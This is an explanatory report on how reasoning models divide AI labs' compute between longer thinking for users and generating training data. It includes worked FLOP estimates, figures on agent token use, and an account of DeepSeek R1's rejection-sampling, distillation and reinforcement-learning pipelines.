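# Reasoning models and the division of AI labs' compute: longer thinking for users versus generating training data

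## Reasoning models and the ways an AI lab uses its chips

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text that is, on average, somewhat shorter than a word. An ordinary chat model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, in which it may try an approach, make a mistake, start again and check the result. Developers call the tokens in this chain of thought thinking tokens. Users often see only a summary of them, but the company running the model needs computing power to generate every one.

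OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. The Chinese lab DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. In *What exactly are “reasoning” and “thinking” models?*, Breunig (2025) credits DeepSeek's free chatbot, which showed its chain of thought, with bringing the idea of reasoning models to the general public.

Ordinary models could already work through a problem step by step when asked, but labs now train reasoning models to do it. The lab gives the model a problem with a checkable answer and has it make many attempts, called rollouts. A verifier, which is a program or another model, decides which rollouts succeeded. The lab then adjusts the model to make text like the successful rollouts more likely, and repeats this over a great many problems. This is a form of reinforcement learning. Raschka points out in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that reasoning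 models usually write more tokens per answer than conventional ones, so the training itself raises the cost of later answers. Developers can raise it further by choosing a higher "effort" setting, or by running the same question several times and taking the majority answer.

Breunig reports that the extra tokens bring large gains in mathematics and coding but only slight ones in qualitative work. In Forethought's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord adds that the amount of thinking can vary with the task, so a deep mathematics problem might get 1,000 times the normal amount of computing while an easy question gets no more than before.

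The same essay reproduces two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on a difficult mathematics benchmark. In one, scores rise as OpenAI uses more computing for reinforcement learning. In the other, they rise as the finished model uses more computing to answer each question. Both charts have logarithmic axes, so each further step up requires multiplying the amount of computing. A lab that wants better answers can therefore use more chips for training or for answering questions, and either use can take a large number of them.

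### Training, inference and the cost of a token

Training changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Inference is running the model to produce tokens without changing its parameters. A lab usually trains a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, the lab trains it further to make it useful. The lab then releases it to customers.

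The two kinds of work have different cost structures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the total computing behind a model as

C(total) = C(train) + Q × C(test)

where Q is the number of queries the model answers and C(test) is the computing for each. One unit of computing in training benefits all Q queries. One unit at the time of answering benefits a single query, and the next customer's question starts from zero. Longer thinking raises C(test), which the lab then pays Q times over. Researchers call this inference-time scaling, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, measures it by the number of tokens the model generates or the number of reasoning paths it explores.

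The usual measure of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Two rules of thumb cover most of what follows. For a model with N active parameters,

- generating one token takes about 2N FLOP;
- training on one token takes about 6N FLOP.

Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and N counts only these active parameters.

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Each parameter is a weight, and the network multiplies an incoming number by that weight and adds the product to a running sum.

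Training starts with the same 2N forward pass. The training program then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the layers to find how to reduce the error. Each layer of this backward pass requires two calculations, each about as large as the forward one. The first gives the effect of each weight on the error, which the program uses to change the weight. The second gives the effect of each input to the layer on the error, which the program uses to continue to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore adds 4N, for a total of 6N. Updating the weights takes little computation by comparison, because the program does it once for a large batch of tokens.

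A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 6 × 10^13 FLOP to write a direct answer of 300 tokens. If it writes 10,000 thinking tokens first, the same answer takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, or 34 times as much. Training once on that whole transcript would take about 6 × 10^15 FLOP.

Both rules are approximations. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives model size and context length as the main factors in how much compute a token takes, and the 2N rule leaves out context length. The model computes each new token from all the earlier ones, so the late tokens in a very long chain of thought take more compute than the early ones.

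The same number of FLOP can also take more chip time in generation than in training. In training, a chip can process all the tokens of a text together, but in generation it must produce them one after another and fetch the model's weights from memory at every step, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. Labs reduce this idle capacity by generating answers to many requests at once. The fraction of peak speed that a workload achieves is its utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and only 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, because so much of reinforcement learning consists of generating rollouts. Its appendix has a still lower range, 1 to 10 percent. If training runs at 30 percent utilisation and generation at 10, the factor of three disappears, and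 generating a token takes as much chip time as training on one.

### Five uses of the same chips

Denain and Wu argue that the research side of an AI company's computing is much messier than in what they describe as the popular picture, which divides computing between training and inference. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, divides a leading lab's chips among six uses. Five uses are enough for most purposes.

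The most visible use is serving customers, paying or free, through chat applications and the interfaces that other companies build on. The computing this takes is called serving compute. Dean counts the monitoring of this traffic for misuse separately, and roughly estimates that it takes a twentieth as much computing as serving, assuming that the monitoring model reads half of all tokens and uses a tenth as much computing per token as the model it monitors.

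A lab also runs its models to produce training material, which may be synthetic data, such as worked solutions that go into the next model's training text, or reinforcement learning rollouts. Both count as data-generation compute. Dean's narrower category includes synthetic data but leaves reinforcement learning under training runs.

Labs also use chips for the training updates themselves, the forward and backward passes that change a model's parameters. These include the final training run, which produces a released model.

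Labs also use some of their compute for experiments. Denain and Wu explain that a lab tries out ideas at various scales before it commits to a final run, and that it trains some models it never releases.

Finally, the lab's own staff use its models to write code and help with research. Dean thought this use was minimal in 2024. To sanity-check the estimate, Dean calculated that it would come to roughly 800,000 tokens per employee per day at a company of 1,000 people. Dean expected the figure to grow considerably as the models improved.

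### Inference by mechanics, training by purpose

Generating training data is hard to classify as either training or serving customers. The chips do the same work as they do for a customer, running a model with N fixed parameters at about 2N FLOP per token. But no customer reads the output, and the lab generates it to train a model. A hypothetical lab with 100 chips shows how much the division of compute depends on which category includes this work.

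| Use | Chips | What the chips do | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40 | Inference | Customers |
| Generating training data | 20 | Inference | The next model |
| Training updates | 25 | Training | The next model |
| Experiments | 10 | Some of each | Research |
| Staff use | 5 | Inference | Mostly research |

At least 65 of these 100 chips do inference if we sort them by the kind of computation they run, while sorting them by purpose shows that 40 serve customers. If the lab moved five chips from training updates to rollouts, the inference count would rise to at least 70, with no change in what customers get. Such a move is realistic because reinforcement learning is "inference heavy", according to the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis.

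So a headline figure for "inference" may mean either thing, and the two can change by different amounts. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later technical report, avoids this ambiguity by separating inference that improves a model's performance for outside users from inference that forms part of a training programme inside the lab. The same distinction divides a lab's whole compute budget into serving compute and research and training compute, which is everything the lab does not use for serving. In the invented lab, serving takes 40% of the compute and research and training take 60%.

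### Do the two pressures cancel?

Reasoning models increase the demand for computing on both sides of that line. If the average answer takes ten times as many tokens, serving the same customers with the same questions takes about ten times the computing, unless the lab finds a way to produce each token with less computing. Breunig therefore lists a larger share of compute going to inference among the effects of reasoning models.

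A model that can think for a long time can also write better training material than one that can't. The Forethought essay suggests that a lab could have a reasoning model generate large numbers of proofs and computer programs, keep the good ones, and add them to the text on which it pre-trains its next model. No program can mark essays right or wrong, so those might go through several rounds of editing and assessment before the lab kept the best. Generating, editing and assessing all this material takes chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* lists the same two uses for extra inference: making a model more capable after its release, and generating high-quality data to train a better one.

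The labs' total stock of chips is growing quickly, so neither serving nor research and training has to lose chips for the other to gain them. The two pressures offset each other if each side's share of compute stays roughly the same, which requires both sides to grow by about the same factor. If serving in the invented lab doubles from 40 chips to 80, research and training have to double from 60 to 120.

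How labs divide their compute matters to people who forecast what AI will do, because they often need to know how much is available to run models but have only the total. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that inference compute grows very roughly 2.5 times a year. They multiply this by a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency and conclude that the "population" of AI systems could grow about 25 times a year. A note explains that the computing capacity of Nvidia's deployed chips has grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019, so inference compute has grown at the same rate if the balance between training and inference has not changed. (A second estimate, based on AI companies' revenue and the falling price of computation, is about 2.7.) If inference instead went from 50 to 60 percent of all computing within a year, inference compute would grow nearly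 2.8 times, and if it fell to 40 percent, about 1.8 times.

In the note, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the balance stays unchanged, but they do not claim that the two pressures cancel. They say 2.5 is a slight underestimate because of recent advances in inference scaling and the possibility of using a wider range of chips for inference, and they mention no offsetting factor on the training side. They also count a lab's internal inference as inference. Under this count, generating more data would increase their figure.

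The research organisation Epoch AI comes closer, because its *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, covers both pressures. In a section headed "Inference compute scaling won't detract from training compute", it predicts, "with significant uncertainty", that labs will end up scaling training and inference at similar levels. Elsewhere it says that inference scaling will probably make training more compute-intensive, since labs will use compute to generate data for reasoning training. But the prediction of similar levels rests mainly on a different argument, from Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. That paper argues that a lab can get the same performance with more training or more inference, and does best to devote comparable amounts of compute to each. Others have adopted this conclusion. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI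 safety*, for example, cites Epoch AI for the expectation that frontier labs will devote similar resources to the two.

Explicit claims that longer thinking and data generation cancel out are hard to find. The idea is better described as an implicit assumption of forecasts that hold the shares of compute steady. MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth rate depends on this assumption, or one with the same effect. Dean's forecast also depends on it, because it keeps a leading lab's division of compute nearly constant through 2026. Dean labels that part of the forecast a best guess.

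## How longer thinking raises the compute spent on users

The computing that a lab uses to serve its customers is the product of three numbers:

serving compute = requests × tokens per request × compute per token

Longer thinking raises the number of tokens per request. By the 2N rule, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14 FLOP. If the model writes 4,500 thinking tokens before the same 500-token answer, it needs about 10^15 FLOP, ten times as much. A service that answers a billion such requests a day would go from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP a day.

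The compute per token and the number of requests also rise. Each token in a long chain of thought takes more compute than a token in a short answer. Because reasoning models can work through long problems, people give them jobs they would never have given a chat model.

### Why a long chain costs more than its token count

The 2N rule leaves out attention, the work of relating each new token to all the tokens before it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate of how many tokens the world's chips can produce, gives the FLOP that attention takes for each token as

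2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

The context is everything the model takes as input, including the question, any documents and the chain of thought so far. Every layer runs the attention step several times in parallel, in units called heads. For each earlier token, a head multiplies out a list of d_k numbers to measure the token's relevance, then adds in a list of d_v numbers that carry its content. The model's design fixes the number of layers, the number of heads, d_k and d_v, but the context grows with every token the model writes, so each new token takes more attention work than the last. If we ignore the question itself, the average context over a chain of L tokens is L/2, so the attention work for the whole chain grows with L². Making the chain ten times as long therefore multiplies the attention work by a hundred, while the work on the weights grows tenfold.

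Memory is often the tighter limit. The model keeps the lists of numbers it computed for earlier tokens in the KV cache, so it doesn't have to compute them again. For each new token, the chips must fetch the weights and this cache from memory. Many users can share one fetch of the weights, because the weights are the same for everybody, but the chips must fetch each user's cache separately.

Epoch AI calculates how many users a model must serve at once before their caches take as long to fetch as the model's weights. Its example is Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes. A user with 8,500 tokens of context has a cache of a little under 0.3 gigabytes, so it takes about 1,800 users to reach that point. At 128,000 tokens, on the same figures, each cache is about 4 gigabytes and 120 users are enough.

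Long contexts also reduce the number of users that a rack can usefully serve at once. Adding users to the batch raises total output at first, because one fetch of the weights serves the whole batch. Eventually the chips' arithmetic units are fully busy, and another user only slows down the rest. In Epoch AI's model, that happens at about 870 users when each has 8,000 tokens of context, and at 130 when each has 25,000.

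Longer contexts greatly reduce the number of tokens the world's AI chips can produce. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 make up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing. If they all ran Kimi K2.6 and every request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, it estimates they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. That falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input and to 0.5 billion, a fortieth of the first figure, with 128,000. Most of that drop comes from reading sixteen times as much input, and the remaining factor of two or three comes from the extra work per token. A long chain of thought lengthens the context in the same way as a long document, and the model has to write it one token at a time.

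### Tokens per request, and the growth of agents

The average request is much shorter than the one in the worked example. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access many companies' models. Epoch AI puts the average request in that study at around 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. The output figure includes thinking tokens, so only a minority of requests can have had several thousand of them.

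Agents use far more tokens. An agent is a model that works on a task by itself, alternating between thinking, using tools such as a program that runs code, and reading the results. Each result leads to a new request to the model, so one instruction from a user can lead to dozens of requests or more. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware benchmark that replays real coding sessions, contexts grow turn by turn to more than 100,000 tokens. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users will accept. An agent writing nonstop at that speed would produce 126,000 tokens in an hour, about as many as 25 of the 5,000-token answers above.

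Some workplaces already use agents heavily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI estimates is around a million output tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. The estimate could be well off if the real ratio is different.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, reconstructed weekly figures for the OpenRouter marketplace from archived web pages and found that coding and general-purpose agents dominated its largest applications by 2026. Programming now makes up half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use. SemiAnalysis has also added agentic coding traffic to a chip benchmark that previously used single exchanges of fixed length.

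Token counts can overstate the computing that agents need, because an agent sends the whole session back to the model at every turn. If a session has 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens, the requests contain 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) tokens in total, or about 2.5 million, although the session itself is only 100,000 tokens long. With a KV cache, the model processes each of those 100,000 tokens once and reuses the stored results on later turns. OpenRouter's totals add input to output, so they would include all 2.5 million. The chips still have to hold the cache and fetch it for every new token, but this takes much less computing than processing the old tokens again.

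### How much of the improvement comes from longer chains

Reasoning models may be better mainly because they write more, which takes extra compute on every user request, or because training has made them better at any length, which takes extra compute only once, during training. Toby Ord tried to separate the two effects in October 2025.

The comparison requires a reasoning model and the ordinary model the lab trained it from, and outsiders rarely have both. Ord used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and assumed that it began as the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. For each benchmark, Ord plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell roughly on a straight line. Ord extended this line back to the number of tokens the ordinary model used. The gap there between the line and the ordinary model's score is the gain from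 training at equal length. The rise along the line from that point to the longest chains of thought is the gain from writing more.

| Benchmark | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
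| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest reasoning chains were about 30 times as long as the ordinary model's answers on MATH and more than ten times as long on GPQA Diamond.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier suggested, using the same pair of models, that about half of the benefit came from training and half from longer chains. They measured the effect of training by switching off the reasoning model's thinking. But even then, the model worked through problems at about twice the length of the ordinary one, so some of the benefit they attributed to training was due to length. Ord's method corrects for this, but its figure of 92 percent on the mock AIME is probably too high, because the ordinary model scored close to zero there and a straight line can't stay accurate for long. When Ord used a curve instead, longer chains still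 accounted for most of the gain.

All of this evidence comes from one pair of models, the newer of which dates from early 2025. The gains from training and from longer thinking also depend on each other, because reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of a chain 30 times as long. Ord's figures mean that users get most of the benefit only if someone pays for the extra tokens, but they don't mean that training contributed little.

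Ord also argued that additional reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for additional thinking. In the charts that OpenAI published with o1, 100 times more thinking raised the score from about 20 percent to about 80, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to about 66. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times more thinking would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that longer chains account for much of the gain and that harder tasks often need more steps. It questions the 10,000 figure because the charts have few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and because labs have probably become much better at reinforcement learning since. Those doubts seem fair, but the split in the table is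 based on firmer data than the comparison of slopes.

Neither calculation shows whether the next generation of models will need equally long reasoning chains for the same problems. In an example from the reply, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on a low effort setting needed about 5 million for the same score.

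### What holds the cost down

Early reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 wrote long chains even for simple questions, and users had no way to turn the thinking off. Most leading models now have several effort settings. Raschka explains that labs usually build these in during training, by including an effort label in the prompt and making tokens more or less expensive to match. For Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, the reward for each rollout probably had a form like

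reward = score for the answer − λ(e) × number of tokens

where e is the effort level named in the prompt and λ(e) is the charge per token, which is smaller at high effort. The company hasn't published the exact formula, but some invented numbers show how it would work. With a charge of 0.1 per thousand tokens, another 2,000 tokens of thinking cost 0.2, and the model gains from writing them only if they raise its chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. With a charge of 0.01 per thousand, 2 points are enough. Over many rollouts the model learns to stop earlier when the label asks for low effort.

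DeepSeek trained separate versions of its V4 model for different thinking modes, each with its own length penalty, and then combined them into one model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also allows a hard limit on thinking length, at which the software ends the thinking and has the model answer. Raschka shows that the scores of one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 level off as effort increases, which gives users some reason not to choose the highest setting every time. A smaller model at high effort can also match a larger one at low effort on some tests, so customers can choose whichever is cheaper.

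A provider can save much more compute by sending easy requests to a small, quick model. Suppose 100 requests arrive, and the model in the worked example would use 10^15 FLOP on each, or 10^17 in total. If 80 of them are easy enough for a model with 10 billion active parameters to answer in 500 tokens without thinking, all 80 together take less than 10^15 FLOP, and the total falls to about a fifth. The 20 hard requests then account for 96 percent of the compute, so doubling the length of their chains would nearly double the total.

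The choice of model can matter even more for agents. Jason Li, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips from 2025 to 2027 could support 30 to 60 million agents at once if they all ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion if they ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). But DeepSeek V4 Pro can't do everything Claude Fable 5 can, and people tend to want agents for the harder tasks.

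Labs also train models to think more briefly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. But the savings don't always match the drop in tokens. In the FrontierMath example, the number of tokens fell more than eightfold but the cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token. If part of that price difference reflects a larger model, OpenAI reduced the number of tokens partly by using more compute for each one.

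The overall cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen very fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the number of tokens models used on benchmarks by the price per token, so that models with cheap tokens but very long chains would not look cheaper than they were. It found that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and late 2025. A later study by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, which Stewart summarises, gives a factor of about 13 a year over the past three years.

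Prices can fall because companies compete harder, even if each answer takes as much computing as before. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which sell at close to cost because anyone can host them. They then divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining factor of about 3 a year came from better methods, including smaller models that match older, larger ones (distillation is one way to make them). This is the most relevant figure for a lab's chips because it approximates how much the computing needed for an answer of fixed quality falls each year.

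Newer chips are also better suited to this kind of work. In November 2026, Li combined data on chip sales with a measure of how well each chip runs agents in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw 8-bit computing power, the usual measure, had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing power therefore does about 1.8 times as much agent work as it did a year earlier. Li's measure, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), includes arithmetic speed as well as memory and the links between chips, which long contexts strain most. Labs can use the added capacity for rollouts as well as for customers.

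### Does cheaper thinking lower total use?

If the compute needed for each answer falls by half and customers ask for 50 percent more answers, total compute falls by a quarter. If they instead ask for three times as many answers as before, total compute rises by half. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal.

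Total use has grown enormously so far. Zhang and colleagues find that OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year, while the price of a token, adjusted for model quality, fell by about 70 percent a year. Customers' spending also rose, about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year on the market. OpenRouter isn't typical, because its customers are developers who switch easily between models, and its revenue has grown faster than that of the largest AI companies. But Epoch AI finds that the number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, as has one estimate of the total across all providers. Even if repeated agent input inflates these counts considerably, it's hard to see how use could have fallen.

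It is harder to say whether lower prices caused the growth, because models became much more capable over the same period. Aubakirova and colleagues compared the prices of different models with their usage and found that demand responds only weakly to price overall, with some evidence of a Jevons effect among very cheap models. This comparison probably understates the response, because expensive models are usually better and people use them for that reason.

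More likely, customers spend the savings on better models. When Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running each benchmark without holding the score fixed, they found that it had stayed flat or risen. The newer models were larger and wrote longer chains of thought, which offset all the savings from efficiency.

OpenRouter's customers behave the same way. A leading model's share of revenue there halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly because customers move to newer models from other companies. In programming, a model's share of tokens halves in nine weeks. At Roodman and Emberson's rate, the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by only about a third in that time, so many programmers have moved on before the old level gets cheap. In translation, leading models don't lose share. Translators seem to have good enough models already, so the falling cost probably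 does reduce the computing per request. But translation is a small part of the traffic, and agents and long chains are most common in programming.

The supply of chips limits how much compute labs can spend on users. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. Li's later figure was 4.6-fold, still well below the tenfold growth in tokens. If demand keeps growing faster than capacity, Epoch AI expects tokens from the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Anthropic has already cut customers' quotas at peak hours. The compute used to serve users therefore grows more slowly than the demand for thinking, and the gap depends partly on how many chips a lab reserves for research and training.

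## How reasoning models produce training data and what it costs

The computing that a lab uses to generate training data is a product of four numbers:

data-generation compute = problems × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt × compute per token

Longer chains of thought raise the last two, as they do for customers' requests. But the lab itself chooses the number of problems and attempts, so it can generate a lot of data or very little.

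Labs train on these attempts in three main ways. They can train a model on only the correct attempts, as ordinary text, use one model's attempts to train a different model, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model also learns from its failures. DeepSeek used all three for R1 and related smaller models, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes them in unusual detail.

### Keeping the correct attempts

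In the simplest pipeline, which researchers call rejection sampling, the lab collects problems with known answers and has a model make several attempts at each. A verifier checks the attempts, and the lab throws away the wrong ones. It then trains the same model or its successor to predict the remaining attempts token by token, much as in pre-training.

Suppose a model solves one kind of problem one time in four. In 16 attempts it will produce about four correct solutions, and after training on those it should succeed more often. The model wrote all the text itself, so the new information comes from the verifier, which identifies the correct attempts.

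DeepSeek collected about 600,000 solutions by sampling several responses to each problem from a partly trained version of R1 and keeping only the correct ones. It checked many of the answers with simple rules. For other questions, it gave its older model V3 the reference answer and had it judge the response. DeepSeek also removed chains of thought that were hard to read because they mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. It then added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other work that needs little reasoning.

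The whole set contained about 805,000 examples and 4.3 billion tokens. V3's pre-training text was more than 3,000 times as large, at 14.8 trillion tokens. Creating the set took 5,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), which DeepSeek prices at $10,000.

### Training one model on another's chains

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller open models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. This technique, called distillation, lets a small model learn from solutions it would rarely or never have found by itself. Once a lab has generated the examples, it can use them to train as many models as it likes. Labs also distil their own large models to get small ones that are cheaper to serve.

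Distillation can replace much of the reinforcement learning that a model would otherwise need. Epoch AI gives two cases from 2025. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on chains of thought from R1 before starting reinforcement learning, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on chains of thought from OpenAI's o3-mini. Reinforcement learning then used less than 1 percent as much compute as pre-training for Nvidia's model and less than 0.01 percent for Microsoft's. Both models got impressive scores, and Nvidia's performed comparably to R1 and o1.

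A lab can also train on data generated on a competitor's chips. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. In a compute budget, the compute Anthropic used to generate those answers counts as serving compute, although MiniMax used the answers as training data.

### Reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental model that preceded R1, by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step used 32 problems. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, for a total of 512, and an attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and for the right format. The training program then compared each attempt with the others at the same problem:

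advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For example, considering only the reward for correctness, which is 1 or 0, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the model to make the tokens of each correct attempt more likely and those of each wrong attempt less likely, in proportion to its advantage. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although the lab has paid to generate it.

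This pipeline constantly needs fresh data because every update changes the model, so the program has to generate new attempts instead of reusing old ones (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*). Labs relax this requirement a little. DeepSeek, for example, generated 8,192 attempts at a time and used them for 16 updates, so the last of those updates relied on slightly outdated attempts.

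R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. As the model improved, its attempts grew longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length, so the data took more compute to generate. After step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the score jumped.

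DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It first trained the model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, rewritten to be easier to read. It then applied reinforcement learning, trained the model on the 800,000 examples, and finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning.

### Thinking at length, then learning to do without it

A lab can also use long thinking to train a model that needs less of it. In the Forethought essay, Ord describes a two-step loop. The lab first makes a model more capable by letting it think for a long time (amplification), then trains a new model to produce the same final answers without the hidden reasoning (distillation). The new model is better than the old one with the same amount of thinking, so the lab can repeat the process starting from the new model.

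The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Its neural network could suggest a move immediately, but it played much better with a search program that ran the network thousands of times to explore possible moves and replies. DeepMind had the network and search play 25,000 games against themselves, then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. This improved the program's play both with and without search. DeepMind repeated the process until the network stopped improving, after 40 days and 29 million games. With search, the program's rating was 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, it was 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

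Ord cautions that this might not work for language models, since the loop could level off quickly, need a larger network each time, or take too long per round. Go also has a perfect verifier, because the rules determine who won. But if the loop does work, the compute a lab uses once to generate training data shortens every later answer, which saves compute.

### The cost of a million problems

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of 1 million problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. It writes 1.6 × 10^11 tokens in total. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, generating them takes 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

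The compute needed for training depends on how many of the attempts the lab trains on. If it keeps one in 16, it trains on 10^10 tokens at 6 × 10^11 FLOP each, which takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP. If it trains on all of them, as in reinforcement learning, it needs 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

| | Generation (FLOP) | Training (FLOP) | Generation's share of FLOP | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
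| Train on one attempt in 16 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^21 | 84% | 97% |
| Train on all 16 attempts | 3.2 × 10^22 | 9.6 × 10^22 | 25% | 70% |

For the last column, we assume a utilisation of 5 percent for generation and 35 percent for training, and divide each amount of FLOP by its utilisation to get chip time. When the lab trains on all 16 attempts, generation takes as much chip time as 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP would at full speed, and training takes as much as 2.7 × 10^23. Generation therefore takes 70 percent of the chip time, though it is only a quarter of the arithmetic. On chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, generation takes about 178,000 chip-hours and training 76,000, which together would cost roughly half a million dollars at $2 per chip-hour.

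The result depends heavily on the two utilisation figures, which are at opposite ends of Denain and Wu's main ranges. If utilisation is 15 percent for generation and 30 percent for training, generation's share falls to 40 percent. If utilisation for generation is 1 percent, the lowest figure in their appendix, generation's share rises to 92 percent.

The example also leaves out the compute used by the verifier. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) counts evaluation separately from rollouts and updates. Comparing a number with the right answer takes almost no compute, but a verifier can also be a language model. A verifier as large as the model it was checking would use another 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP to read every attempt once. Chips process input text much more efficiently than they generate new text, so the extra chip time would be smaller than that figure suggests.

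### How much chip time rollouts take in practice

In most published measurements, rollouts take more than half of the time in reinforcement learning. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier figures of roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and, for long outputs, more than 90 percent. In their own tests, rollouts took 49 percent of the time with fairly short responses and 58 percent with long chains of thought. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65 percent across four training algorithms, and *ROSE* (2026) reports more than 70 percent for agents.

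Part of the reason is the limited speed of the chips' memory, which *SortedRL* (2026) identifies as the main constraint on rollouts, as it is in most serving. Some attempts also take much longer than others, and in a basic setup the program can't update the model until the last one finishes. In *EfficientRollout* (2026), which tested a model with 7 billion parameters, half of the attempts finished within 13 seconds and 99 percent within 30, but the whole batch took 88. Most of the chips' capacity was idle for most of that time. In *BatchGen* (2026), waiting for the last eight or fewer of 256 attempts took up 30 to 80 percent of the rollout time.

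Engineers can recover some of this time with better scheduling. In tests with a 14-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, rollouts took 1,946 seconds of a 3,135-second training step, or 62 percent. The scheduling system in *TAILROLL* (2026) cut rollout time by a third and the whole step by 22 percent.

A lab can also use separate chips for generating and training, so that both run at once. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the number of machines for each. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the institute used 20 machines for rollouts and 8 for training, so rollouts had 71 percent of the chips. Even so, the training machines spent three quarters of their time waiting for data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it used 7 machines for rollouts and 2 for training.

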